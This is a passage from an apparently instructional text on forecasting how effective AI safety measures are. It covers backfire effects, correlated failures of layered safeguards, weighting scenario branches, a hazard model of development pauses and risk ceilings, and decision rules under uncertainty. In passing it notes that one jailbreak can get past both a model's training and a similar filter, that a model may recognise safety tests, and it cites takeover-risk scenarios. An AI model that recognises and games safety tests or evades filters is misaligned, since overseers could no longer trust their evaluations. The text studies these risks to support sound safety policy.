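A pessimistic branch of 10% doesn't allow for a measure backfiring, and the Hub's newest round includes a possible example. *Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19 Vaccination* (Nande, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) projected that starting a universal vaccination campaign in late June instead of mid-August would prevent another 15,000 hospital admissions, with a 95% interval from 33,000 fewer admissions to 3,000 more. Vaccinating earlier could plausibly increase admissions if protection fades before winter.

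AI safety measures can backfire because of how people respond to them. Suppose a measure would remove a share e of the risk if nobody changed their behaviour, but people respond in a way that multiplies the risk by k. Then

**Effectiveness after people respond = 1 − k × (1 − e)**

False confidence is one such response. A company whose model passes a new safety test might stop having staff review suspicious conversations. If the reviews had been preventing half the harm, dropping them doubles the risk, so k is 2. Another response is faster deployment, where a company that trusts its new safeguard might release a model to twice as many people, or before fixing other problems. Capability spillover, which is progress in AI capabilities that results from safety work, could also raise k.

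| Effectiveness if nobody responds | Value of k that cancels the benefit | Effectiveness if k is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | −80% |
| 40% | 1.67 | −20% |
| 80% | 5 | 60% |

A weak measure backfires much more easily than a strong one. The worst case is a measure that people trust a lot but that does very little.

Users can also move to unprotected systems. This causes net harm only if the new system is more dangerous than the old one was before the safety measure was added. Otherwise it can at most cancel the measure's benefit, because the users who leave are no more dangerous than before. Suppose a company already blocks half of all dangerous requests, and a stricter filter removes 40% of the remaining risk from users who stay. Users who leave for an open-weight model with no safeguards become twice as dangerous as they were. If those users accounted for more than 29% of the risk before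 the stricter filter, the filter does more harm than good. At 43%, its effectiveness is −20%, meaning that total risk rises by 20%.

A forecaster should include a harmful branch when the measure could backfire in a specific way, and should describe how. An encrypted store for model weights might not need a harmful branch, but it is hard to justify leaving one out for a public certificate that a model is safe.

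### The argument that safety makes the first failure worse

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that harm is what we should expect from safety measures in general. Their example of the climber and the chalk illustrates an argument with four premises:

1. A safety failure will happen at some point. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
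2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we adopt safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise and expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety gets progressively harder to achieve, while causing damage takes no precision. They think using AI to improve safety wouldn't solve this, because even if AI's power to protect matched its power to harm on average, its power to harm would sometimes be greater, and later lapses would do more damage.

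People who favour mitigation reject the second premise, because we can limit the damage from a failure, much as a net would catch the climber. Cappelen and colleagues think undoing damage is even harder than preventing it. They concede that some measures both prevent and mitigate. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher but also let her slow her fall, so they might be a good idea.

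The third group, whom they call holists, look beyond the first failure. Holists argue that we might learn from it, that the benefits of AI might outweigh it, or that a larger disaster might be coming whatever we do, in which case we should still prevent the smaller ones on the way. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their argument applies again after each failure, and that the benefits are speculative. They accept that the net effect of preventing the smaller disasters is complicated, but add that AI will attract more funding if it seems safe, which could make the larger disaster happen sooner.

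The formula for people's responses also shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose a measure permanently prevents a share e of failures and delays the rest until they do k times as much damage. Expected damage is k × (1 − e) times what it would have been without the measure. If failure is certain, e is zero, so any delay that makes the failure worse does harm. If the measure prevents 40% of failures, the damage has to grow by more than two thirds before the measure does harm. Cappelen and colleagues believe the damage could grow without limit, in which case only near-perfect prevention would be enough. They don't show that it would grow that much during the delay caused by any particular measure.

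The third premise doesn't fit every measure either. A comment on the LessWrong post about *AI Safety* objects that the argument leaves out pausing AI development, which some safety advocates consider the central measure and which keeps AI from advancing further. The argument is strongest against measures that make a system reliable enough to deploy more widely without making its eventual failure less likely. It is a good reason to include a harmful branch when forecasting the benefits of those measures.

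### Measures that fail together

Developers rarely rely on one measure, and forecasters often multiply the shares of risk that each one would leave. Two measures that each remove 80% of a risk would then leave 20% × 20%, or 4%, but this is correct only if they fail independently. The share left could be as high as 20% if they fail in exactly the same cases, or as low as zero if each stops everything that gets past the other.

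Suppose both measures apply to the running example's 1.5 points of covered risk, and the first removes 1.2 points, leaving 0.3. The second then removes another 0.24 points if the two are independent, none if they fail together, and all 0.3 if they complement each other perfectly. A forecaster who knows exactly how well each measure works alone still can't tell which of these is right.

Risk analysts compare layered protections to slices of Swiss cheese, where harm gets through only if the holes line up. Svarc describes how Cappelen and other philosophers have also used this comparison to analyse whether humanity would survive very powerful AI. Holes in AI safeguards could line up because a jailbreak that gets past a model's training may also get past a filter built on a similar model, or because a model that recognises one safety test may recognise the others.

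Skilled attackers alone can make the failures of two measures strongly dependent. Suppose 10% of the risk comes from experts whom neither measure can stop. For each measure to remove 80% of the total risk on its own, it must stop about 89% of the rest. Even if the two fail independently among ordinary attackers, about 11% of the total risk remains, nearly three times the 4% that multiplying suggests. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the experts, so a third measure of the same kind would barely help. A measure that stopped only experts could remove most of it.

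The forecaster's own uncertainty creates a similar problem. Suppose two measures rely on the same technique, so that both are 10%, 40% or 80% effective, with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%. If we use their average effectiveness of 39%, we estimate that together they leave 61% × 61%, or 37%, of the risk. But if we calculate what they leave in each branch (81%, 36% and 4%) and then average, we find that 43% of the risk remains. Forecasters should therefore combine the measures within each branch before they average across branches.

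### Whether to give the branches probabilities

The Hub doesn't normally assign probabilities to its scenarios, which are needed only for combining them into a forecast. Leaving them out makes sense when the forecaster wants to show what follows from each assumption and let readers judge how likely the assumption is. However, a reader who wants a single number must then supply weights, and may simply average the branches. In the running example, equal weights give an average effectiveness of 43% and a benefit of 0.65 points.

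*Ensemble2* (Bay, St-Onge et al., 2024) merged the Hub's four scenarios into one projection after the fact. It took the median across scenarios at each percentile, which treats all four alike, and suggests weighting them as a possible refinement. It warns that the method may not suit scenarios that weren't designed to bracket the uncertainty. A forecaster estimating a measure's benefit can average over its effectiveness but not over whether it is in force, because the benefit is the difference between outcomes with and without the measure.

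The number of published scenarios that assume something is a poor guide to its probability. *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings* explains this problem in the climate scenarios collected by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Pollsters can reweight an unbalanced sample because they know the population it should represent, but nobody can say whether the climate scenarios should represent every plausible future or only those that someone has modelled.

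Survey figures can also be mistaken for weights. In the first results from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the figure for rapid progress by 2030 was 23%. A comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) says the institute reworded its report after criticism, because the experts had predicted what share of the panel would say that the rapid scenario fitted best. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it and a 77% chance that no one would.

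A more direct method is to divide the range for effectiveness halfway between neighbouring branches, ask an expert how likely each part is, and use those probabilities as the branches' weights. For branches at 10%, 40% and 80%, the boundaries are 25% and 60%. The expert might see a 30% chance that effectiveness is below 25%, a 50% chance that it is between 25% and 60%, and a 20% chance that it is higher. If the forecaster adds a harmful branch at −20%, the new boundary is −5%, and the expert might put a 10% chance on anything below that. In the last column, this 10% is subtracted from the pessimistic branch's weight.

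| Branch | Effectiveness | Benefit (points) | Weight | Weight with harmful branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −20% | −0.3 | | 10% |
| Pessimistic | 10% | 0.15 | 30% | 20% |
| Central | 40% | 0.6 | 50% | 50% |
| Optimistic | 80% | 1.2 | 20% | 20% |
| **Mean effectiveness** | | | **39%** | **36%** |
| **Expected benefit (points)** | | | **0.585** | **0.54** |

The harmful branch lowers the expected benefit by only 0.045 percentage points, but it adds a one-in-ten chance that the measure raises the risk from 2% to 2.3%. The expected benefit alone doesn't show this chance, because it is 0.54 points both here and under the starting weights, which had no harmful branch.

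Weights on two axes need more care, because multiplying them assumes the axes are independent. Suppose the baseline risk is 1% in a slow world and 5% in a rapid one, and the slow world is three times as likely, so the average baseline risk is 2%, as in the running example. If mean effectiveness is 39% in both worlds, the expected benefit is 0.585 points. If mean effectiveness is instead 47% in the slow world and 15% in the rapid one, the average is still 39%, but the expected benefit falls to 0.405 points because the measure works worst where the risk is highest. The forecaster should therefore ask for separate effectiveness weights for each pace of progress.

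As Runge and colleagues note, forecasters can update the weights when new evidence arrives. Suppose a trial of the measure goes well, and the forecaster thinks this had a 60% chance in the optimistic branch, 30% in the central one and 10% in each of the other two. The forecaster multiplies each weight in the last column by the matching chance, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The new weights are about 3% for the harmful branch, 7% for the pessimistic, 50% for the central and 40% for the optimistic. Mean effectiveness rises from 36% to 52%, and the expected benefit from 0.54 points to 0.78.

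## Running the branches through a risk model

Some measures reduce risk only indirectly. A pause in AI development, for example, gives researchers time to learn how to make later systems safer. Its effectiveness depends on how much they learn, how dangerous the later systems would have been, and how much risk existing systems pose during the pause. A risk model lets a forecaster vary each of these factors separately instead of guessing one percentage for all of them.

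In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) builds such a model to study proposals for slowing the development of the most powerful AI. The model's central unknown is how much risk a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. Gan estimates it from a published judgment about how far one policy would lower the risk, then uses the estimate to study other policies.

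### The judgments that go in

The judgments come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post by a group that forecasts AI development. The post proposes that independent assessors with access to the leading American companies estimate how much existential risk each one creates, and that the government cap that risk. It illustrates the proposal with figures that such assessors might reach. At full speed, companies would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. The chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that period would be 75%. With the cap, it would be around 40%, and the United States would still be ahead of China.

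The post gives these numbers "for the sake of example", and its writers say they are highly uncertain about how fast AI will progress and how hard it will be to make safe. In the example, the regime lowers the risk from 75% to 40%, a reduction of 47%. Saeri and colleagues' survey produced a similar figure, 44%, for a different set of measures, but that was an average of experts' answers, while the 47% comes from a single worked example.

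### Hazard and safety knowledge

Gan measures danger as a hazard, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Here the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Hazards add up over time, and the total H gives the probability:

**P = 1 − exp(−H)**

A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%. A 75% probability corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, and a 40% probability to 0.511.

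Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the hazard by exp(−S). When S is 0.69, the hazard is half what it would be without that knowledge, and when S is 1.39, it is a quarter. In the main version of the model, knowledge gained from an early system protects equally well against every later one.

The hazard has two sources. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, so it grows each month. Step hazard comes from each advance to a stronger model, and Gan assumes it depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Slower development therefore adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, unless researchers use the extra time to learn something.

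Gan also has to decide when the danger arises. At full speed, developers cross the second half of the capability range in the last three of the 18 months, and three quarters of the danger comes then. The hazard rises from about 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end. A pause at the start therefore appears to add little risk, because AI is still fairly safe at that point.

### From a 40% risk to 8.3% a month

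To get a number for safety research, Gan treats the risk-assessment regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the period. Capability and the supply of computing power stand still during the pause. Safety research continues at its usual 5% share of computing power, and development afterwards follows the same path as it would have without the pause. The total hazard is then

**H = h₀ × (1 − exp(−12σ)) ÷ σ + exp(−12σ) × 1.386**

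where σ is the yield, the amount of knowledge that a month of research adds, and h₀ is the first model's state hazard, 0.00235 a month. The first term is the danger during the pause, which shrinks as knowledge grows. The second is the full-speed hazard, reduced by a year of extra knowledge.

Gan then solves for the yield that makes the risk 40%:

1. A 40% risk requires a total hazard of 0.511.
2. The pause itself accounts for about 0.018 of this, which leaves 0.493 for everything afterwards.
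3. Dividing 0.493 by 1.386 gives 0.356, so a year of research has to remove about 64% of the later hazard.
4. The yield is −ln(0.356) ÷ 12, or 0.0861. Each month of research multiplies all later hazard by exp(−0.0861), or 0.917, which removes 8.3% of it.

Putting the yield of 8.3% a month back into the equation gives a 40% risk because Gan chose the yield to produce that answer. The match is no evidence that a pause would work. If the blog post's figure had been 60%, the same steps would have given a yield of 3.6% a month, and the model would have reproduced the 60%. Gan acknowledges this, calling the scenario's magnitudes "judgments, not estimates".

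Small changes in the judgment also affect the fitted yield. In a companion paper, Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), raising the judgment from 40% to 50% lowers the yield from 0.086 to 0.060, and lowering the judgment to 30% raises the yield to 0.117.

### Branches for the yield

Gan solves the equation only for the fitted yield. The other rows below are new calculations that use the same equation but scale the yield by 0, 0.5 and 2 and keep the full-speed risk at 75%.

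| Yield | Later hazard removed per month | Risk after the pause | Benefit (points) | Share of risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.7% | −0.7 | −1% |
| Half the fitted value | 4.2% | 57.2% | 17.8 | 24% |
| Fitted value | 8.3% | 40.0% | 35.0 | 47% |
| Twice the fitted value | 15.8% | 17.1% | 57.9 | 77% |

The risk rises slightly in the first row because the world spends an extra year with the first model and learns nothing from it. The rise is small only because Gan assumes that model is nearly harmless. If that model's state hazard were ten times as high, a pause without learning would raise the risk from 75% to 81%.

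The forecaster should calculate the risk in each branch and average only at the end, as with measures that rely on the same technique. If the yield is equally likely to be zero or twice the fitted value, running the model on the average yield gives a risk of 40%, but averaging the risks from the two branches gives 46%.

The table holds the full-speed risk at 75% in every branch, which assumes that the AI systems are less dangerous in themselves whenever research is less productive. Researchers learn during full-speed development as well as during a pause, so with less productive research, the same systems would pose a full-speed risk above 75%. Gan also runs the model with the danger of the systems fixed and the full-speed risk free to change. Halving the yield then raises the full-speed risk to 93.5%.

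The next table shows the same four branches with the danger of the systems held constant. Gan reports the first three full-speed risks, and the other values again come from the model's equations.

| Yield | Full-speed risk | Risk after the pause | Benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 99.6% | about 0 |
| Half the fitted value | 93.5% | 80.9% | 12.6 |
| Fitted value | 75.0% | 40.0% | 35.0 |
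| Twice the fitted value | 31.6% | 5.8% | 25.8 |

The benefit of a pause no longer rises steadily with the yield of research. When research is very productive, ordinary development already produces enough knowledge to remove much of the risk, which leaves less for a pause to remove. The branch with the most productive research is the safest, but a pause removes more risk in the branch with the next most productive research.

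A forecaster who starts from a survey answer about the overall risk at full speed should hold that risk fixed, as in the first table. One who has separate evidence about how dangerous the systems would be without safety work should use the second table.

### Promising both a ceiling and a deadline

Gan mainly asks whether a regulator who doesn't know the yield can guarantee both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a deadline. Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 for the whole industry, or about 1.6% per company if there are three, close to the AI Futures Project's example of 1%. Under the deadline, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, so development may take at most 30 months. The 12 months are the post's estimate of how long China would need to catch up if American development stopped.

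Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. To bring the hazard below the ceiling, safety knowledge S has to reach ln(57), or about 4.05, which halves the hazard nearly six times. Knowledge grows fastest when all computing power goes to safety research. That is 20 times the usual share, but because of diminishing returns, knowledge grows only 2.74 times as fast, at 0.236 a month. At that rate, S takes 17.2 months to reach 4.05.

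This fits within 30 months if the yield is at its fitted value. If the yield is below 0.57 (17.2 ÷ 30) of that value, it doesn't fit, and no rule can satisfy both promises.

A yield above 0.57 isn't necessarily enough, because a company that spent everything on safety research would never develop the final model. Gan finds a rule that works, called learn-then-replay, but it needs a yield of 0.69. The company spends all its computing power on safety research for 12 months, then follows the full-speed development path exactly a year late. Gan assumes that computing power quadruples in a year, so the company can then match the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research. It is unknown whether any rule works for yields between 0.57 and 0.69.

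Learn-then-replay leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe at a yield of 0.69 and a 2% risk at the fitted yield. Customers get no AI services until month 30, so they lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

The judgment concerned one policy and one level of risk, but combined with the rest of the model, it implies that a regulator who can't rule out a yield of half the fitted value can't promise to meet both this ceiling and this deadline. The margin is thin, though. If the post's 40% had been 50%, the fitted yield would be 0.060, or 0.70 of its present value, which would barely be enough for learn-then-replay if everything else stayed the same.

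The 0.57 also depends on the choice between the two tables above. Gan calculates it with the danger of the systems fixed at 2.82. Gan derives that figure, which nobody judged directly, by taking the hazard implied by the 75% and removing the protection that the fitted yield would have provided by then. If the full-speed risk is fixed at 75% instead, a formula in Gan's appendix gives a limit of about 0.45. Half the fitted yield would then no longer make the two promises impossible, although it might still not be enough.

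### Starting from a lower risk

Many forecasters would consider 75% far too high. Gan cites Samotsvety's forecast of a 25% chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. These figures don't assume an 18-month rush to superhuman AI, so they can't directly replace the 75%, but they are a reason to try lower values. Gan reruns the model at 25%, 10% and 5%, with the pause still cutting the total hazard by about 63%.

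| Full-speed risk | Risk after the pause | Benefit (points) | Ceiling in Gan's rerun (per month) | Minimum yield if the ceiling stays at 0.0492 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 35 | 0.0492 | 0.57 |
| 25% | 10.1% | 14.9 | 0.0102 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 3.8% | 6.2 | 0.0037 | 0.21 |
| 5% | 1.9% | 3.1 | 0.0018 | 0.11 |

Gan's thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 are the same in every rerun because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion to the risk, which keeps the final model's hazard at 57 times the ceiling. Their constancy is therefore not evidence that they are robust. The last column shows what happens if the regulator keeps the original ceiling, a case Gan doesn't study. At a full-speed risk of 25%, the yield then has to be only 0.35 of its fitted value to pass the first test. A regulator who believes the risk is lower can therefore make a stricter promise with the same evidence about research, or the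 same promise with much weaker evidence.

The reruns also show that the simple benefit formula is limited because the share of risk a measure removes depends on the baseline risk. The pause removes 47% of the risk when the full-speed risk is 75%, but about 63% when it is 5%, even though research is equally productive in both cases. When the risk is very high, some of the catastrophes that the extra knowledge prevents would be followed by others that it doesn't prevent. Applying the 47% figure to a baseline risk of 5% would give a projected benefit of 2.3 percentage points, while the model gives 3.1. For risks of a few percent, such as the 2% in the running example, hazard and probability are almost the same and the simple formula works well.

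### What the same yield implies for other policies

With the yield fixed, Gan can estimate the effect of policies that the original judgment didn't cover. The table shows how far risk falls from 75% at each of four yields. Gan adjusts each policy to use exactly one year of delay, except the one that only moves computing power from customers to safety research, which involves no delay.

| Policy | Quarter of fitted yield | Half | Fitted | 1.5 times |
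|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research | 15.3 | 34.7 | 58.6 | 68.1 |
| One-year pause, with research computing moved to safety | 20.8 | 35.0 | 54.8 | 65.5 |
| More safety research at customers' expense, no delay | 7.4 | 14.9 | 29.1 | 41.0 |
| One-year pause, with all computing serving customers | 6.4 | 8.2 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| Ceiling on hazard | −24.5 | −20.8 | 10.5 | 60.1 |
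| AI research may use only older models | −12.1 | −6.4 | 6.8 | 20.3 |

The top two policies reduce the risk a lot at every yield shown, because they put much more computing power into safety research early on. The last two slow development mainly at the end, when the models are already dangerous. The extra months are worth the exposure if research is productive, but in branches with a low yield they add danger and little protection, so the policies increase the risk.

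The row for the ceiling shows a problem with the calibration. The blog post estimates that a cap on assessed risk would lower the risk from 75% to about 40%. The ceiling is the closest equivalent to that cap in Gan's model, but at the fitted yield it lowers the risk only to 64.5%. The model instead reproduces the post's estimate for a pause, which is a different policy from the one the post was assessing.

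If Gan had assigned the 40% to the ceiling instead, the yield would have been between 1 and 1.5 times its present value. The risk estimate also depends heavily on how companies comply. Under Gan's ceiling rule, they carry on as usual until they reach the ceiling and then slow down. Under learn-then-replay, they obey the same ceiling at the same yield, and the remaining risk is 2%. So even a forecaster who knew the yield exactly could put the risk under this ceiling anywhere from 2% to 64.5%.

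Other features of the post suggest that the fitted yield is too high. The AI Futures Project favours risk assessment over simpler rules partly because companies would get credit for precautions other than delay, such as withdrawing a model caught misbehaving, choosing safer but more expensive designs, or paying for closer monitoring. In his calibration, Gan attributes the whole fall in risk to a year of ordinary safety research. If half of the fall in total hazard came from these other precautions, the yield would be about 3.3% a month, or 39% of the fitted value.

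The post's arithmetic doesn't clearly include a year of delay either. The post equates a 40% total risk with roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. At that rate, the total risk would be 42% over 18 months, which matches, and 59% over 30 months. The 1% figure is approximate, but it fits at least as well with a regime that makes the same 18 months safer as with one that adds 12 months.

These objections would move the 8.3% figure in opposite directions, so they don't establish whether it is too high or too low. However, they show that the yield depends as much on the policy chosen to represent the regime as on the 40%.

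### The assumptions that carry the results

Learn-then-replay works only if what researchers learn from early models still protects against much stronger ones. Gan tests a version in which half of the knowledge becomes useless over the full range of capability. The rule then needs a yield of 1.07 times the fitted value instead of 0.69, so it fails even if the original judgment is right. Lengthening the full-speed path from 18 months to 36 has a smaller effect, lowering the two thresholds from 0.57 and 0.69 to 0.50 and 0.59.

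Whether knowledge carries over also affects when a pause should happen. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down matters most late in the process, partly because smarter AI systems would help with safety research. In Gan's scenario, the best time for a one-year pause is the beginning, even if the yield triples as AI improves. The best time moves to the tenth month only if the yield triples and half of the early knowledge is also lost. Waiting then increases the benefit of the pause from 44.8 to 47.9 points. In this model, better research tools justify waiting only if early safety work also applies poorly to later systems. Researchers could test this by checking whether methods developed on one generation of models still work on the next.

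These results all assume that companies obey the rule, that regulators can measure the hazard, and that a foreign rival does nothing except catch up on schedule. In the terms used earlier, they are closer to measures of efficacy than of effectiveness. A forecaster who expects half-hearted compliance should lower the projected benefits before using them.

In the most pessimistic branch, where nobody learns anything during the 12-month pause, the supply of computing power can determine whether the pause raises or lowers the risk. The equation for the pause keeps computing power constant, and the risk then rises by 0.7 points. In practice, companies would probably keep installing chips. When Gan lets computing power grow, the same pause lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because developers resume with more chips and spend less time at the later, more dangerous levels of capability. If the pause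 starts in month 15 instead, it raises the risk by 7.7 points, because the world then spends the year with a much more dangerous model.

The 4.7-point fall depends on assuming that an advance in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. If faster advances are more dangerous, the rush after the pause could cancel the gain or turn it into a loss. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that unused computing power could pile up under an international agreement and cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends. A forecaster who includes a branch in which researchers learn nothing from the pause should therefore state what happens to the supply of chips and whether speed itself adds danger.

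## Deciding while effectiveness is unknown

A government or company usually has to accept or reject a measure before anyone knows which branch is true. Comparing cost with benefit is easier if both are in percentage points of risk. The running example assumes the harm would cost $100 billion, so a $300 million measure costs the equivalent of 0.3 percentage points of risk. The weights below come from the invented expert and leave out the harmful branch.

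| Branch | Weight | Benefit (points) | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 30% | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Central | 50% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Optimistic | 20% | 1.2 | 0.9 |

### Break-even effectiveness

Break-even effectiveness is the lowest effectiveness at which a measure is worth its cost:

**Break-even effectiveness = cost ÷ (baseline risk × coverage)**

The break-even effectiveness here is 0.3 ÷ 1.5, or 20%. Calculating it requires no estimate of the measure's actual effectiveness, and the decision is clear if the whole plausible range is above or below 20%. A range of 10% to 80% leaves the decision open because it includes values on both sides, but people may find it easier to judge whether a measure is more than 20% effective than to estimate its effectiveness from scratch.

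The effectiveness threshold depends heavily on the baseline risk. It is 40% if the baseline risk is 1% and 8% if the baseline risk is 5%. If the baseline risk is below 0.4%, even a perfectly effective measure isn't worth 0.3 points.

A measure can also be worth adopting when it will probably fall short of the 20% threshold. For example, a measure with a 60% chance of being 10% effective and a 40% chance of being 80% effective will probably fall short, but its average effectiveness is 38%.

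### Expected net benefit

The expected net benefit is the expected benefit minus the cost. In the example it is 0.585 − 0.3, or 0.285 points, so a decision-maker who follows this rule adopts the measure. The rule requires the same inputs as the break-even calculation, plus a probability for every branch.

### The largest regret

Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for the branch that proves true. Adopting the measure leads to regret only in the pessimistic branch, where it is 0.15 points. Rejecting it leads to regret of 0.3 points in the central branch and 0.9 in the optimistic one. The minimax-regret rule is to pick the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here means adopting the measure. The rule can be applied without knowing the probability of each branch.

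A more cautious rule compares only the worst results. Adopting the measure could lose 0.15 points and rejecting it loses nothing, so this rule rejects it. A company's headquarters that follows the same rule will never invest in a project that might produce nothing, however good the project could be. *Robust Capital Budgeting* (2026), a study of how headquarters can fund projects without knowing how productive they are, uses regret to avoid this problem. The problem also applies to a safety measure that might not work, at least when the baseline risk is the same in every branch. If the baseline risk could be as high as 5%, the worst case has that 5% risk whether or not the measure is adopted. In that case, even a 10% effective measure removes 0.375 points and is worth adopting.

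Sometimes a decision-maker can adopt a measure for part of a population. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, shows that splitting the population then minimizes the largest regret whenever the better option is unknown. The share that gets the measure is the largest regret from rejecting it divided by the sum of the largest regrets from rejecting it and from adopting it. In the example, this is 0.9 ÷ 1.05, or 86%, and the largest regret falls from 0.15 to 0.129 points.

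If the decision-maker chooses the 86% at random, the split is also an experiment, and the decision-maker can adjust the share as results come in. Manski has found that people object to such proposals because similar people get different treatment, and he replies that everyone has the same chance of each treatment beforehand. For an AI safeguard that covers 86% of accounts, the bigger difficulty is that attackers could keep opening accounts until they found one without it.

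### The value of finding out first

If the decision-maker could learn the true branch before choosing, the decision would change only in the pessimistic branch, where the change would avoid a loss of 0.15 points. That branch has a 30% chance, so the knowledge is worth 0.045 points, or $45 million, which is the most that any study of the measure's effectiveness can be worth for this decision.

If risk and cost both build up evenly over the five years, waiting more than about eight months for a study does more harm than good, even if the study is certain to give the right answer. Adopting the measure now and dropping it if the results are poor avoids most of the harm from waiting, provided that people can still drop it then.

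With the harmful branch included, perfect knowledge would be worth 0.09 points, but a realistic study may be worth nothing. The trial considered earlier has a 30% chance of a good result, which would raise the expected benefit from 0.54 points to 0.78. A bad result would lower it to 0.44, which still exceeds the measure's cost of 0.3. The decision-maker would adopt the measure either way, so the trial has no value for this decision. If the measure cost 0.5 points, a bad result would change the decision, and the trial would be worth 0.044 points.

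### When the rules disagree

At a cost of 0.3 points, adopting the measure is the better choice under both expected value and minimax regret. The next table covers other costs, with the same three branches and weights.

| Cost (points) | Break-even effectiveness | Expected net benefit | Largest regret: adopt | Largest regret: reject | Value of knowing the branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20% | 0.285 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
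| 0.63 | 42% | −0.045 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.114 |
| 0.9 | 60% | −0.315 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.06 |

Expected value favours adopting a measure when its cost is below the average benefit, here 0.585 points. When the only options are adopting and rejecting, minimax regret favours adopting if the cost is below the midpoint of the highest and lowest benefits, here 0.675 points. The rules disagree when the cost is between those two figures. At a cost of 0.63 points, for example, expected value favours rejecting the measure and minimax regret favours adopting it.

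Adding the harmful branch lowers the midpoint to 0.45 points and the average to 0.54. For costs between those figures, minimax regret now rejects the measure and the average favors it, reversing the earlier disagreement. The midpoint would fall just as far if the harmful branch had a 1% chance instead of 10%. Whoever chooses how extreme the branches are can therefore determine the decision, possibly without noticing.

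### How much to spend

A government that funds safety research also has to decide how much to spend, so it needs to know how the benefit grows with spending. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports doing much more to prevent catastrophes, even without giving special weight to future generations. Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) estimates how much to spend on reducing AI risk.

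Jones starts from an extinction risk δ₀, of which spending could at most remove a share φ. A further parameter, ξ, is the share of that removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate. If total spending is G years of GDP, then

**Remaining risk = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^G]**

In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1% and both φ and ξ are 50%. Spending one year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, spending a second year's would lower it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending would lower it below 0.5%. Jones has no evidence for particular values of φ and ξ, so the simulations draw φ from between 0 and 100% and ξ from between 0 and 99%. They also vary δ₀ from 0% to 2%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption, and Jones uses that figure as the baseline.

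| Case | Best spending (share of GDP per year) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Average of 10 million simulations | 8.1% |
| The same, with a risk of up to 10% | 20.7% |

In the main set of simulations, the best amount to spend is at least 1% of GDP in 65% of cases and zero in 33%. It is zero when the risk is low and spending achieves little. In the baseline case, dividing either φ or ξ by five reduces the best amount to zero.

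The 8.1% is an average of the best amounts for people who each know the true values. A government has to pick one amount without knowing them, and the best single choice can differ from that average. For example, if the baseline case and a case where spending achieves nothing are equally likely, the average of the two best amounts is 7.9%, but the best single choice in Jones's model is 8.3%.

A more serious problem is that the spending in the baseline result costs more than its benefit is worth. Spending 15.8% of income every year for ten years costs 1.58 years of income, or about $88,000 per person at the $56,000 of annual consumption that Jones uses. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The equations include ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year when calculating the sacrifice.

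Counting all ten years of cost reduces the best amount of spending in the baseline case from 15.8% to zero. After the same correction, only one of the 12 individual cases Jones reports supports any spending, the one that also gives weight to a future generation. The correction would also raise the share of simulations in which the best amount is zero to well above a third.

Safety spending may still be worthwhile. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs a tenth of a year's income. After Jones's adjustments for discounting and for people being ten years older, a life is worth about 122 years of consumption, so the spending breaks even if it lowers the risk by 0.08 percentage points, or 8% of a 1% risk. Jones's baseline assumptions imply a reduction of only 3%. But they also imply that spending a whole year's American GDP, about $27 trillion, would remove just a quarter of the total risk,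 and the first few billion dollars might achieve far more than that suggests. The spending is justified if the true reduction is more than 8%, but nobody has measured it.

### What complete safety would be worth

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) avoids the question of effectiveness by valuing the complete removal of risk. It compares a future in which AI may cause human extinction with one in which AI is certainly safe but people permanently give up a fixed share of their consumption. With 30% annual growth and a 3% discount rate, people should be willing to give up 87.5% of consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

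That is an upper limit for any measure that removes only part of the risk. The other rows below come from applying the same equations to imperfect measures, assuming that people pay only if they survive.

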